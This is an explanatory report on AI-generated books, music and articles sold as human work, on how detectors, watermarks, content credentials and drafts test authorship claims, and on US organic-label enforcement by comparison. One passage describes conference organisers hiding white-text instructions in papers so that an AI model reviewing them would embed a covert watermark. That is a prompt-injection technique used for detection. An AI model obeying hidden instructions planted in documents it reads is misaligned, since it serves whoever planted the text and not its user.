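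Authors who don't use AI may lose more from the number of AI books than from the lack of disclosure about them. Among novels with no detected AI text, average revenue per book was lower for 2025 releases than for 2023 releases in seven of eight genres. The exception was fantasy, supernatural and horror fiction, the group that AI reached last, where average revenue rose by 35%. This suggests that AI books may be reducing other books' revenue, but genres differ in many other ways. Reimers and Waldfogel found that authors who were publishing before language models have released more books since then. The two findings are compatible, because an author can publish more and earn less on each title.

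A more widely quoted comparison is weaker evidence. Between early 2023 and early 2026, the sample's quarterly revenue rose about ninefold, but it was split among about 19 times as many novels. Some of the drop in revenue per novel would have happened without AI, because the sample starts with books released in January 2023. Titles accumulate every quarter, and most novels sell fewer copies as they age.

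### Suspicion in customer reviews

Few of the low-star reviews that Dibia examined accused a bestseller of being AI-written. The accused books ranked no lower on their categories' bestseller lists than the others, with a median position of 5.5 against 7.0, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The study included only bestsellers, so it can't show whether suspicion kept other books off the lists.

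Many of the accusations are also poor evidence. Two were about books published in 2018 and 2019, before ChatGPT existed. Dibia could sort 36 reviews by the evidence they gave. Seven gave none, and another seven mainly complained that the content was shallow. A shopper who reads such a review can't tell whether the reviewer has spotted AI or just disliked the book.

### Two novels under suspicion

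Suspicion of AI use did far more damage to *Shy Girl*, a horror novel by Mia Ballard, because a major publisher had taken it on. Ballard published it herself in February 2025. An editor at Wildfire, a Hachette imprint, bought it directly from her, without an agent, while it was at the top of Amazon's horror chart, according to the New Statesman (2026). The British edition came out that November and sold 1,800 print copies, according to The Washington Times (2026).

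Readers complained about the prose of *Shy Girl* for months. In March 2026, Hachette took the book off its website shortly after *The New York Times* approached the company with evidence of AI use (Publishers Weekly, 2026). It discontinued the British edition and cancelled the American one, which was due that spring. The founder of Pangram had run a test suggesting that AI generated 78% of the text, according to The Week's *Shy Girl and the ‘uncertain new era’ of AI books*. That score is a detector's estimate and doesn't prove who or what wrote the book.

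Hachette says it made its decision after a lengthy investigation and requires authors to disclose whether they used AI, Futurism reports. Ballard denies using AI herself and blames an acquaintance she hired to edit the self-published version. If her account is right, she lost both editions over AI use she had not knowingly hidden.

*Daggermouth*, by H. M. Wolfe, drew similar suspicion, but the consequences were much milder. Simon & Schuster had bought the self-published novel in a seven-figure deal. According to ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a blog about AI and copyright, *The Atlantic* then reported that Pangram had rated the book about 60% AI, but acknowledged there was "no definitive proof" that Wolfe had used AI. Mohit Iyyer, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, told the magazine that a wholly human book was extremely unlikely to score that high. Wolfe and the publisher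 both deny that AI wrote it, and the hardcover came out as planned, according to Author Media (2026).

A seller's losses from exposure therefore depend heavily on how the publisher responds. A self-published author has no publisher to cancel the book and is much less likely to attract a journalist's attention. Chakrabarty and colleagues flagged 2,880 novels as AI-heavy and named none of them. Nobody has counted how many of the novels' authors have been publicly accused, but even 30 would be only about 1%.

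### Music

Streaming services receive huge numbers of AI songs that hardly anyone plays. Deezer, which scans new uploads with its own detector, counted about 10,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day in January 2025. A year later it counted about 60,000, or 39% of everything it received. In late 2025 it estimated that AI tracks made up around 0.5% of all streams, and that up to 85% of the streams of AI music in 2025 were fraudulent. If the 0.5% figure is right and 85% of those streams were fraudulent, people chose to play AI tracks in fewer than one stream in a thousand.

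Most of those streams were therefore meant to collect royalties, not to deceive listeners. A fraudster uploads songs and has automated accounts play them. On most services, royalties come out of a shared pool, so fake plays take money from other musicians. Deezer says it excludes the fake plays it catches from its royalty payments.

AI helps the fraudster by supplying enough songs to keep the fake plays from standing out. A 2024 federal indictment in New York accused the musician Michael Smith of collecting more than $10 million this way. According to the indictment, he once calculated that 1,040 accounts playing 636 songs a day each would produce 661,440 plays a day, worth $3,307 at half a cent per play. That many daily plays of one unknown song would attract attention, but spread over 200,000 AI-generated songs they come to about three plays each.

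AI music is also passed off as human work to real listeners. In June 2025 a rock band called the Velvet Sundown appeared on Spotify with named members, band photographs and a biography, and it soon had more than a million monthly listeners. Journalists and listeners doubted that the members were real, and Deezer had already marked the music as possibly AI-generated. A man posing as the band's spokesman added to the confusion. In July the band's Spotify profile changed to describe a "synthetic music project" made under human direction with the support of AI. Many listeners may have found the songs through playlists and never read the biography, so the listener count doesn't show how many people the invented members deceived.

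### Newspapers and magazines

The University of Maryland's *AI Use in Newspapers Is Widespread, Uneven and Rarely Disclosed* covers 186,000 articles that 1,500 American newspapers published in the summer of 2025. The AI detector Pangram classed 9.1% of the articles as AI-generated or mixed, but only 1.7% at papers with a circulation above 100,000. The researchers read 100 of the flagged articles and found that only five disclosed any use of AI. Several of them work for Pangram, which benefits from evidence that detectors are needed.

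The detector can't show who knew about the AI use. A reporter may have used AI without telling the editor, or the newspaper may have chosen to automate its weather reports. Readers probably don't much mind AI in a weather report, but they would mind an article that quoted people who don't exist.

An example from 2025 is Margaux Blanchard, a supposed freelance journalist whose work appeared in *Wired*, *Business Insider* and other publications. The editor Jacob Furedi grew suspicious when she pitched him a story about a former mining town in Colorado and he could not find the town. In August the trade journal *Press Gazette* reported that at least six publications had removed her articles. *Wired* had run her piece about couples who marry in Minecraft. Its editors began to doubt her when she would not provide the details their payment system needed. Two AI detectors then rated the article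 as probably human, and the editors concluded that it was fabricated only after checking the story itself and questioning her further.

An outsider who used the same detectors to count AI articles would have recorded the *Wired* piece as human work. The editors found out because they were dealing with the supposed author and had to pay her. Amazon also has to pay its authors, but a payment system can confirm that an author exists without confirming that she wrote the book.

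### Paid online work

Researchers often pay people small sums online to summarise texts, label data or answer surveys, because they want to know how people think or write. An AI answer is almost useless for that, so nearly all of the payment is a premium for human work.

In 2023, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West paid 44 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to summarise abstracts of medical papers. They estimated that between 33% and 46% had used a language model, based on a detector trained for the task and keystroke records, which show whether someone typed or pasted an answer. The sample was small and the task suits AI unusually well, so the estimate is weak evidence about other kinds of online work. In a later survey by Zhang, Xu and Alvero, about a third of participants on another site, Prolific, admitted having used AI to help answer open-ended survey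 questions.

Some of these workers may have seen nothing wrong with using AI. In a larger follow-up, Veselovsky and colleagues found that about 30% used a model when the instructions did not mention AI. Asking workers not to use one and making it harder, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut that share by about half. The workers who stopped may not have known the researchers minded, or may have found cheating too much trouble. Those who carried on after being asked not to were passing off AI work as their own.

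## Testing a claim that a person made something

Most estimates of hidden AI use in novels and newspapers, and several public accusations against writers, are based on one detector, Pangram. Their reliability depends on how often Pangram is wrong. Buyers and publishers can also look for marks that a camera or an AI tool has attached to a file, or ask the maker for drafts and recordings of the work in progress.

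### How AI detectors reach a verdict

*Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (Saha, Juneja and colleagues, 2026) describes two families of text detector. Developers train the first, which includes the commercial detectors Pangram and GPTZero, on human writing and AI versions of it so that it learns to tell them apart. The second uses an existing language model to measure how predictable a text is. AI models tend to choose likely words, so more predictable writing gets a higher AI score. Binoculars, an open-source detector in this second family, compares two models to allow for subjects in which unusual wording is normal.

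AI detectors can mistake predictable human writing for AI output. Fu and Hanaki (2025), in *Paying AI to Detect AI*, mention detectors that labelled the US Constitution and passages from the Bible as AI-generated. Those texts appear so often in training data that language models can predict almost every word.

Detectors for AI-generated pictures and music look for traces that generators leave in the file. Many generators first produce a compressed version of a picture or song and then expand it, which can leave regular patterns too faint to see or hear. These patterns differ between generators, so a detector may miss the output of a new one. Resizing or compressing a file can also weaken the patterns.

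A detector flags a work as AI-made when its score passes a threshold. The false-positive rate is the share of human works it flags, and the miss rate is the share of AI works it fails to flag. Lowering the threshold catches more AI work but also flags more human work. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) compared seven detectors and found that the commercial detector Originality.ai caught more AI text but also flagged more human text.

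### Error rates on unedited text

*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) is one of the main independent tests of AI detectors. According to Chicago Booth, the study took human passages ranging from under 50 words to about 1,000, had four popular models write similar ones, and ran both through three commercial detectors (Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai) and one open-source model. Only Pangram could keep its false-positive rate at or below 0.5% without losing accuracy. The Decoder, a news site about AI, reports that Pangram made almost no errors on medium and long passages. GPTZero and Originality.ai did well on long passages but struggled with very short ones. The open-source model wrongly flagged up to 78% of human text, according to a 2025 brief on the study from BFI at the University of Chicago.

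A larger test of false positives used web pages from before 2022, when AI text was rare. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, ran Pangram 4 on 20,100 such pages, and it flagged two. Pangram reports a matching rate of about 1 in 10,000 in *All About False Positives in AI Detectors*. The company donated scans to the project but had no say in the research.

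On the same 20,100 pages, a smaller open version of Pangram flagged 1,593, or 7.9%. The researchers had set its threshold to flag 1% of the human text in standard test collections, so the error rate on real pages was about eight times as high. A detector's published error rate may therefore not hold for kinds of writing its developers never tested. Pangram's own error rates range from 0.003% for books to 0.23% for recipes.

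Pangram misses more AI text than one might expect from these false-positive figures. Visokay and colleagues' results imply that Pangram 4 caught about 87% of the AI text in RAID, a large public test collection made mostly with 2023-era models. It caught 71% of AI text in languages other than English.

#### Short texts

A detector adds up small pieces of evidence across a text, so its score varies more when the text is short. Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, worked out how much this matters. Suppose a developer chooses a threshold on passages of N tokens (words or parts of words) and then applies it to passages of n tokens. If the average score for human text stays the same, the false-positive rate becomes

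1 − Φ(z√(n/N)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and z is the number of standard deviations between the average human score and the threshold. For a 1% rate, z is about 2.33. At half the original length, the rate rises to 5%, and at a quarter of it to 12%.

Janga and Zhan checked the formula on real detectors. A Binoculars threshold meant to flag 5% of human passages at 200 tokens flagged 29% at 10 tokens. Another detector, whose average score for human text falls as passages get shorter, flagged only 1% of human passages at 10 tokens but missed nearly all the AI text. Setting a separate threshold for each length kept false positives at about 5%, but the best of the three open detectors caught only 59% of AI passages at 200 tokens. A product description or song lyric may be too short for such tools to classify.

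### Human writing that AI has polished

Editing AI text makes a detector less likely to catch it. A different problem arises when a person writes a text and AI tidies it. Saha and colleagues took 3,499 peer reviews of scientific papers, all from 2017 or earlier, and had language models polish some and write others from scratch. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) did something similar with abstracts of papers from 2013 to 2015.

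| Text | Study | Flagged by Pangram | Flagged by GPTZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews written entirely by AI | Saha and colleagues | 98.3% | 95.8% |
| Human reviews, unedited | Saha and colleagues | 0% | 1% |
| Human reviews, polished by AI | Saha and colleagues | 3.1% | 3.4% |
| Human abstracts, unedited | *Why AI Detection Fails* | 0% | 0% |
| Human abstracts, lightly edited by AI | *Why AI Detection Fails* | 64% | 38% |

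The two studies counted flagged texts differently. Saha and colleagues counted a polished review only if the detector called it "AI", not "mixed", while the abstracts study counted any score above 0.5. The AI models may also have rewritten the abstracts more heavily than the reviews. In *Almost AI, Almost Human* (2025), earlier versions of Pangram and GPTZero flagged 43% and 65% of human texts, respectively, after extremely minor AI edits.

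Whether these flags are mistakes depends on what the author claimed. A flag on an AI-polished page is correct if the book's label says the author used no AI, but it is a false accusation if the label allows help with grammar. *'Your AI Text is not Mine'* (2026) found that no detector was consistently best across different definitions of AI text. An author may not know about the polishing, which is roughly Mia Ballard's account of what happened to *Shy Girl*.

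Detectors also disagree with each other. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), the newspaper study described earlier, tested GPTZero on 500 articles that Pangram had rated AI and 500 that it had rated human. The two detectors disagreed on 118 articles whose true origin is unknown, and only Pangram flagged AI in 108 of them.

### From a passage to a whole book

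Even if a detector rarely errs on a single passage, the chance that it wrongly flags a person rises with the number of passages they submit. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) studied applications to a master's programme that asked for five essays. The detector Pangram labelled 1.4% of the 2020 essays, which predate ChatGPT, as AI or mixed, but 6.3% of that year's applicants had at least one such essay. If the errors had been independent, the figure would have been 6.8%, so they seem to have fallen almost at random rather than on a few writers. Counting only the "AI" label cut the share of wrongly flagged applicants to 0.2%.

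Pangram divides a text into windows, and an 80,000-word novel contains about 200 windows of 400 words. Version 3.3, which Chakrabarty and colleagues used on their 14,419 novels, has a reported false-positive rate of 0.04%. If that rate applied to each window independently, about 8% of novels written entirely by humans would have at least one flagged window. Some of the books in their "up to 25%" group may therefore contain no AI text.

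Their 25% cut-off protects authors much better, because 50 windows would have to be wrong at once. That protection weakens if an author's style causes the same error repeatedly. Saha and colleagues raise this possibility but can't test it with their short reviews. In May 2026 Pangram flagged all twelve 400-word chunks of "The Serpent in the Grove", a prize-winning story by the Trinidadian writer Jamir Nazir, according to anotherpanacea's blog post *Stylometric Summer?*. Twelve unrelated errors in a row are practically impossible, so either AI had a part in the text or something throughout the story misled the detector. The prize's organisers later reviewed the story and concluded that Nazir had not used AI.

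### What a flag means for the author

The chance that a flagged author is innocent depends on how many authors use AI. Suppose 200 of 1,000 books contain substantial AI text, about the share that Chakrabarty and colleagues found. A detector that catches 90% of them and has a 1% false-positive rate would correctly flag 180 and wrongly flag 8 of the 800 human books, so about 4% of the flagged authors would be innocent.

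Suppose instead that only 20 of the 1,000 books contain substantial AI text, as might happen at a publisher that chooses its authors carefully. The same detector flags 18 books correctly and about 10 wrongly, so 35% of the accused authors are innocent. This share is higher because there are fewer guilty authors. At a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000, the expected number of wrong flags falls to 0.1, and about one accused author in 200 is innocent.

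People often skip this step. In *Scanning for Pangram errors*, the organiser of a romance-book community takes the 1-in-10,000 rate to mean that a flagged text has a one-in-ten-thousand chance of being human. The rate is the share of human texts that Pangram flags. In a group of 10,000 books with no AI text, Pangram would flag about one, and any book it flagged would be human-written.

A clean result helps an honest author less than it seems to, because sellers who set out to deceive may use models or editing that detectors handle badly. In the first example, 812 books pass the detector and 20 of them contain AI text, so passing lowers the chance that a book contains AI text from 20% to 2.5%. If the detector caught only 30% of the AI books, 140 of them would pass, and the chance would fall only to 15%.

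### False accusations

Nazir was the Caribbean winner of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize, and readers began sharing Pangram's verdict on his story soon after *Granta* published it. The Commonwealth Foundation, which runs the prize, examined the regional winners' drafts, timestamped files, notes and outlines, and cleared the stories. *Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize following AI review* (Repeating Islands, 2026) reports that Nazir then won the overall prize from 7,806 entries. *Granta* had already ended its long partnership with the prize, so future winners lose a prestigious place to publish, although nobody has accused them of anything. *Write Me a Commonwealth Story* (Kejera, 2026) notes that someone also ran every winning story since 2012 through Pangram without the writers' permission.

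The Caine Prize cleared Simbarashe Kundizeza after a similar review. *The Atlantic* defended its article about him by telling NPR that Pangram had rated all 25 previous winners as entirely human. That is some evidence that Pangram doesn't routinely flag prize-winning African fiction, but a detector that wrongly flagged 5% of such stories would clear all 25 more than a quarter of the time. The much larger test on web pages is stronger evidence of a low error rate, but it didn't include literary fiction, and rates can differ sharply between kinds of writing. On 50-token passages, one of Janga and Zhan's thresholds flagged 13.2% of human writing from Wikipedia and 0.8% from news stories.

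Bias against people who write in a second language probably varies by detector. NPR cites a 2023 Stanford study in which many detectors misclassified their writing as AI-generated, and says that most studies of Pangram, a newer product, have not found this problem. Isley and colleagues found no higher false-positive rate for international applicants or for those who had taken an English test.

A detector with equal error rates across groups can still lead to unequal treatment, because people choose whose work to check. If readers put 1,000 human-written stories by African writers and 100 by European writers through a detector with a 1% false-positive rate, they will wrongly accuse about ten Africans and one European. In *Zimbabwe’s Caine Prize winner rejects claim he used AI* (Mutsaka, 2026), Kundizeza said that such technology should not create a bias against people writing about their own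 cultures.

Students also bear much of the harm from false positives. Fu and Hanaki cite publicised misconduct cases and delayed graduations that followed such errors. A student usually has less help than a prize winner, whose reputation also matters to the organisers.

People may also trust detectors more than they should. Fu and Hanaki asked participants to estimate how much of a news article AI had written, and let them pay for help from a ChatGPT-based detector or another participant. Participants offered more for the detector, though it didn't improve their accuracy any more than another participant did. With articles from the newer of two models, people did better than the detector. After feedback on their performance, participants were more likely to raise their offers for the detector.

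### Watermarks and content credentials

An AI company can hide a watermark in whatever its tool produces, as Google does with its SynthID system. In one published method for text, the software uses a secret key at each step to split the vocabulary into "green" and "red" halves, and nudges the model towards green words. Someone with the key can later count the green words. A person writing without the tool will pick green words about half the time, so the chance of at least 140 in a 200-word text is less than one in ten million. In a 20-word caption, the same proportion is 14 green words, and the chance of getting at least that many is about 6%.

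The organisers of ICML, a machine-learning conference, found a way to make other companies' models leave such a mark. According to Saha and colleagues, the organisers hid instructions in white text in the papers they sent out for review in 2026, so that a model reading a paper would put a covert watermark in its review. This worked because the organisers supplied the papers, but someone buying a novel has no control over what the author gave the model.

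Content credentials are signed records attached to a file. They follow a standard from an industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). The camera or editing program records what it did, computes a digital fingerprint of the file, and signs both with a secret key. Software that opens the file computes the fingerprint again. If the two fingerprints match and the signature is valid, neither the file nor the record has changed since the signing. Meta and TikTok use the standard to label AI-generated media.

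A valid mark from an image generator is strong evidence that the generator made the picture, though it doesn't show how much work a person did before or afterwards. A missing mark shows very little, because the seller may have used a tool that adds no marks, or a website may have dropped the record when it resized the picture. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 pictures are AI-made and 60% of those still carry a mark. The other 80 are among 880 unmarked pictures, so an unmarked picture has a 9% chance of being AI-made. If only 10% carry a mark, the chance is 18%, close to the 20% chance for any picture in the group.

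Camera credentials can directly support a claim that a person took a photograph, because the camera signs the image when taking it. But a camera will also sign a photograph of an AI picture on a screen. In 2025 Nikon revoked the certificates for its Z6III after a photographer showed that the camera could sign a picture it hadn't taken. Writers have no close equivalent. A word processor could sign a record that someone typed 80,000 words, but the record couldn't show that the typist had thought of them.

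### Evidence of how a person worked

Drafts are the easiest evidence of human work to provide, because most writers produce them anyway. According to the Caine Prize, Kundizeza spent 27 hours on his story and had four Word documents from before the final submission. Judging them was much harder and took a month-long review with an independent digital-forensics investigator. A dishonest author could have a model write rough versions, or copy its text out slowly, so the saved files matter less than whether they fit with emails and other people's memories.

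An edit history, which records each change as the author types, is harder to fake than a few files. A plausible one for a novel would need months of pauses, deletions and changes of mind. Recording one takes almost no effort if the author turns it on before starting, but whoever checks it can see every abandoned sentence. It also can't rule out that the author was copying from another screen.

Filming a writer at the keyboard doesn't show where the words came from. Filming works better for painting or pottery, where the viewer can watch the object take shape. Someone still has to watch the footage, and 27 hours of it for one short story would take more than three working days at normal speed. Artists already worry that process videos are becoming easy to fabricate.

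Interviewing an author may take only an hour, and she should be able to say why a character changed or what she cut. The editor Jacob Furedi began to expose Margaux Blanchard partly by questioning her about her pitch. But someone who has studied an AI-written book can prepare answers, and an honest author may be shy or may have forgotten. Comparing the book with the author's earlier work is also inconclusive, because writers change style and improve. Kundizeza made this point when people treated the difference between his winning story and his older writing as suspicious.

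Live performance is the hardest of these to fake. A singer who performs without a backing track shows that she can sing, and a portrait painter can work in front of the sitter. The audience is already paying for the concert, so proving this adds little cost. But a concert doesn't show who composed the songs, and a novelist who writes a good page under supervision shows only that she could have written her book.

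Proof that someone used AI can turn up without any investigation. In 2025, readers of a self-published romance novel found that the author had left in a chatbot's reply about rewriting a passage in another writer's style. One such sentence is enough to refute a claim that an author wrote without AI, but no single sentence, file or hour of film can prove the claim. Even after a month of work, the Caine Prize found only "no evidence" of generative AI, which is weaker than proof that nobody used it. Honest authors also have to save their evidence before anyone doubts them. A novelist who deletes old drafts as she goes may have nothing to show when a detector flags her book.

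## Organic food: how a process label is policed

Organic farming, like human authorship, is a credence attribute, meaning one that buyers can't check for themselves. Grain from a sprayed field can look, taste and test the same as grain from an unsprayed one. Shoppers still pay a large premium for the organic label, which the United States has policed under one federal standard since the early 2000s.

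### What buyers pay for the label

*Changes in Retail Organic Price Premiums from 2004 to 2010* (Carlson and Jaenicke, 2016), a study for the U.S. Department of Agriculture (USDA), estimated the organic premium from household barcode scans of food purchases. A statistical model separated the effect of the organic label from those of package size, brand, store type, region and month. In 2010 the premium was 82% for eggs, 72% for milk, 60% for salad and 54% for canned beans, according to USDA's summary.

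USDA's *Investigating Retail Price Premiums for Organic Foods* reports that all 17 products studied cost more in their organic versions, with premiums above 20% for all but spinach. Most premiums fluctuated without a clear trend, but those for spinach, canned beans, granola and coffee generally fell, and those for yogurt and strained baby food rose. These estimates are sixteen years old, and USDA has discontinued its *Organic Prices* series, which covered farm and wholesale prices.

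An honest farmer spends part of the price premium on the higher cost of growing organic crops. A farmer who sells conventional grain as organic avoids that extra cost and still collects the premium.

### How a crop becomes organic

The Organic Foods Production Act of 1990 made USDA responsible for defining "organic." USDA's rules exclude genetically modified crops, antibiotics, growth hormones and many synthetic chemicals, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Organic Agriculture Standards* (2025). Land must also go three years without prohibited chemicals before its crops qualify. USDA leaves most of the checking to private companies and public bodies that it accredits as certifiers. In January 2025, 47,566 farms and businesses held certificates.

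A farm applies for organic certification by sending a certifier a written plan of how it will grow and handle its crops. The certifier reviews the plan, sends an inspector and decides whether to certify the farm. The farm pays the certifier's fees, then pays again every year to stay certified. It must keep records for at least five years and open its fields, buildings and books to inspectors, including the parts of the business that aren't organic. eCFR's *Subpart E—Certification*, the current text of the federal rules, requires an inspector to visit every year and certifiers to make unannounced visits to at least 5% of their clients.

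Inspectors rely heavily on mass-balance checks, which compare what a farm could have produced with what it sold. A farm with 500 acres of organic corn yielding 130 bushels each can honestly sell 65,000 bushels. If it sold 200,000, the rest would have come from somewhere else. The closest equivalent for writing is to check how fast an author publishes. Nobody writes 200 novels in a year unaided, but an author who uses AI for one book a year would pass.

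Certifiers must also test products from at least 5% of their clients each year for chemical residues, and pay for the tests themselves. If they tested only that minimum and chose clients at random, a farm would have a 70% chance of going seven years without a test. Under eCFR's *Inspection and Testing, Reporting, and Exclusion from Sale*, a farmer can't sell a crop as organic if it contains a prohibited substance at more than 5% of the level allowed in ordinary food. Smaller traces, which can come from a neighbour's spray, don't disqualify it.

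A test that finds no residue is weak evidence that a farmer followed the organic rules, just as a missing watermark is weak evidence that a person made an image. AP's *Former Kan. ag businessman ran one of the biggest frauds in history* (2020) explains that residues wash away, so an inspector has to take the sample at the right time. A laboratory can identify genetically modified corn, but no test shows that a farmer grew ordinary corn organically.

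Every imported organic shipment must also have an electronic import certificate giving its origin, quantity and type, which officials compare with customs records. In 2025, 95% of the certificates matched, according to *National Organic Program (NOP) Update for the National Organic Standards Board* (Tucker, 2026). Jennifer Tucker runs the National Organic Program, the USDA office that oversees the label.

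Farms that break the rules usually get a chance to correct the problem. If they fail to, the certifier can suspend or revoke their certification. USDA can also fine them and refer serious cases to prosecutors. The maximum fine was $22,392 per violation as of June 2024 and rises with inflation.

### The Randy Constant fraud

Between 2010 and 2017, Randy Constant, a farmer and grain dealer from Chillicothe, Missouri, sold more than 11.5 million bushels of grain for at least $142.4 million, and falsely marketed over 90% of the grain as organic (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of Iowa, *Field of Schemes Fraud Results in Over a Decade in Federal Prison*). In 2016 his sales equalled about 7% of the comparable organic corn grown in the United States and 8% of the organic soybeans. Farmers fed most of the grain to chickens and cattle, so thousands of shoppers paid extra for meat wrongly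 sold as organic.

The fraud probably began earlier, in 2006 or 2007, according to AP. In 2007 Constant sold a railcar of organic soybeans to a Nevada company that made soybean oil. One of its customers had the beans tested and found they were genetically modified. The company lost $100,000 and reported the problem to its certifier, the state of Nevada, but never heard back from USDA. Constant denied wrongdoing. After that, AP reports, he stopped selling genetically modified grain as organic, a kind of cheating that a laboratory could easily detect.

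He didn't need forged certificates for much of this, because he had certified fields in Nebraska and Missouri and told customers that the grain came from them. Some of the grain came from other growers, some came from certified fields sprayed with banned chemicals, and some was a mixture of organic and conventional grain. Much of it went through his Iowa brokerage, Jericho Solutions.

A related guilty plea shows how Constant also tried to get more land certified. In May 2015 his associate Steven Whiteside signed a form stating that he owned or farmed certain parcels and that nobody had used chemicals there for three years, though he had no connection with the land. Constant co-signed as the applicant, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Western District of Missouri's *Chillicothe Man Pleads Guilty to His Role in $142 Million Fraud Scheme*. Such a form can defeat a mass-balance check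 because extra certified acres make larger sales look plausible.

Constant also passed inspections. Maryann Kohl, an organic farmer who knew him, inspected his operation for his certifier around 2007 or 2008 and found nothing wrong. She told *The Kansas City Star* that she had not been lenient, and that if he was hiding something, he hid it very well. Residue tests were not a serious obstacle either. In a 2010 audit, USDA's inspector general found that none of the four certifiers it examined, which were responsible for 5,000 farms and businesses, was testing for residues.

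A competitor eventually noticed that Constant was selling too much grain at too low a price, and its tip led to an investigation. Constant didn't have access to enough organic land to grow what he sold. In June 2017 federal agents searched his home and took records that showed the scale of the fraud. Shoppers could not have detected it from the meat, but a rival knew roughly how much organic grain existed and what it cost to grow.

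In August 2019 a judge sentenced Constant to 122 months in prison, and he killed himself three days later. Three Nebraska farmers who had grown grain for him received 3, 20 and 24 months, and each had to forfeit $1 million. John Burton, a Missouri farmer, got nearly two years (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of Iowa, *Missouri Man Sentenced to Nearly Two Years in Prison*). Whiteside pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour.

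A smaller case followed in Iowa, where Mark Haines pleaded guilty in April 2023 to mail fraud and conspiracy to defraud the United States. A judge later sentenced him to 33 months. The main violation was planting treated seed and selling the grain as organic, according to *Sigourney Man Sentenced to Mail Fraud and Defrauding the IRS*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Iowa. Treated seed has a chemical coating that a test of the harvested grain may not reveal.

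### The 2024 rule and what followed

Congress ordered tighter controls in 2018, and USDA published them as *National Organic Program (NOP); Strengthening Organic Enforcement* (2023). Farms and businesses had to comply by 19 March 2024. Several of the checks described above date from this rule. It made unannounced inspections compulsory, where USDA had previously only recommended them, and it requires inspectors to do mass-balance and traceability checks at their visits. It also more than doubled the maximum fine, which had been $10,000.

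The largest gap was in the middle of the supply chain, where many brokers and traders could buy and sell organic goods without a certificate. A false claim could enter there without an inspector checking it. Most of these businesses now need certification, and containers that never reach shops must carry an organic label, according to Hogan Lovells' *USDA issues final rule strengthening oversight and enforcement of its organic regulations*. Certified businesses must also write fraud-prevention plans, and organic imports from every country now need an import certificate.

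The extra checks have been hard to administer. Some businesses had to wait for certifiers to process their applications, and USDA told Congress that it struggled with the volume of import certificates. Its electronic system issued 302,599 of them between March 2024 and early December 2025.

Enforcement has increased over the past decade. In 2013 USDA fined 19 farmers and food companies a total of $87,000, according to NPR's *Can you trust that organic label on imported food?* (2014). In the 2025 fiscal year its fines totaled more than $845,000. Complaints rose over the same period from about 200 a year to 755. These figures could reflect more fraud, more policing or both. The 2014 article said there was little evidence of widespread fraud, while Constant was selling millions of dollars' worth of false organic grain every year.

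Most complaints are about uncertified businesses making organic claims, often on a website, rather than schemes like his. Such businesses accounted for 69% of USDA's open cases at the end of 2023, while 12% of open cases involved fraud. Of the 499 cases USDA closed that year, 60% ended with the business complying voluntarily.

Import figures since the rule took effect are harder to interpret. USDA works with customs officers to stop suspect shipments or divert them into the conventional market.

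| Organic imports | 2025 | January to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked | More than 20 tonnes, worth over $20,000 | More than 417 tonnes, worth over $8.3 million |
| Diverted to conventional sale | 12,000 tonnes, worth about $7.7 million | 62 tonnes, worth about $37,000 |

The 2026 figures come from The Gilmer Mirror's *Organic Insider* (2026), a reprint of a USDA bulletin. The goods officials stopped in six months were worth more than those stopped in all of 2025, but weighed only about 4% as much. The average tonne was worth about 27 times as much as in 2025, so the rise in value reflects which goods officials caught more than how much fraud there was. Organic imports were worth $5.7 billion in 2024, according to Agri Marketing's *Organic Food Import Values Have Increased to $5.7 Billion*. Goods blocked or diverted in early 2026 came to roughly 0.3% of half a year's trade at that level,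 and no one knows how much of the rest was falsely labelled.

Two cases show the new controls working together. At the port of Long Beach, officials sampled pea protein because they considered it high-risk. One shipment displayed the USDA seal but had no valid import certificate, and another tested positive for a banned substance. Officials kept more than 21 tons out of the country and suspended the exporter's certification, according to USDA's *Organic Insider*. Irregularities in import data also led investigators to two companies that had imported Chinese goods without certificates and sold them as organic. The inquiry into one of these companies spread to its supplier, which temporarily lost its certification.

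It is unclear whether USDA can keep this up. The organic office doubled its staff after 2017, according to Non-GMO Report's *Organic farmers, certifiers express concerns about USDA Strengthening Organic Enforcement rule*. The Cornucopia Institute, which campaigns for strict organic rules, says in its *Recap of the Rescheduled Fall 2025 National Organic Standards Board Meeting* that the Trump administration has since cut staff at the office and across USDA by about 30%. If both figures apply to the office, it still has about 40% more staff than in 2017, but it also has many more documents to check.

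Tucker's office at USDA is also encouraging certifiers to concentrate on the riskiest operations. She told the organic standards board in May 2026 that she would rather see a four-hour inspection that finds fraud than an eight-hour one that doesn't, the Organic Trade Association (2026) reports. Focusing on risk would have helped catch Constant, whose sales were plainly too large for his land, but it could make small-scale cheating easier.

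### The gain from one truckload

Constant charged an average of about $12.40 a bushel. AP estimates that the grain was worth about half that, so the false label added roughly $6.20 a bushel, or nearly $5,000 for an 800-bushel truckload. His gain was smaller, since some of his suppliers knew about the fraud and would have wanted a share.

The maximum fine of $22,392 would cancel the gain from one truckload if the chance of being caught were at least 22%. For a hundred loads, the outcome depends on how USDA counts violations. If it fined the seller for each load, the same 22% chance would be enough. If it treated the whole season's false paperwork as a single violation, the seller would gain nearly $500,000 and risk a fine of $22,392.

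Actual fines are usually far lower. USDA levied $845,000 in 2025, or about $1,200 for each of the 700 cases it resolved. That is a quarter of what one false truckload would earn, though many of the cases were trivial. Settlements can also be lenient. In October 2026 a Vermont orchard that had appealed a USDA decision agreed to pay for two unannounced inspections over two years and to undergo a review of its organic plan, among other conditions, according to USDA's *Settlement Agreements*.

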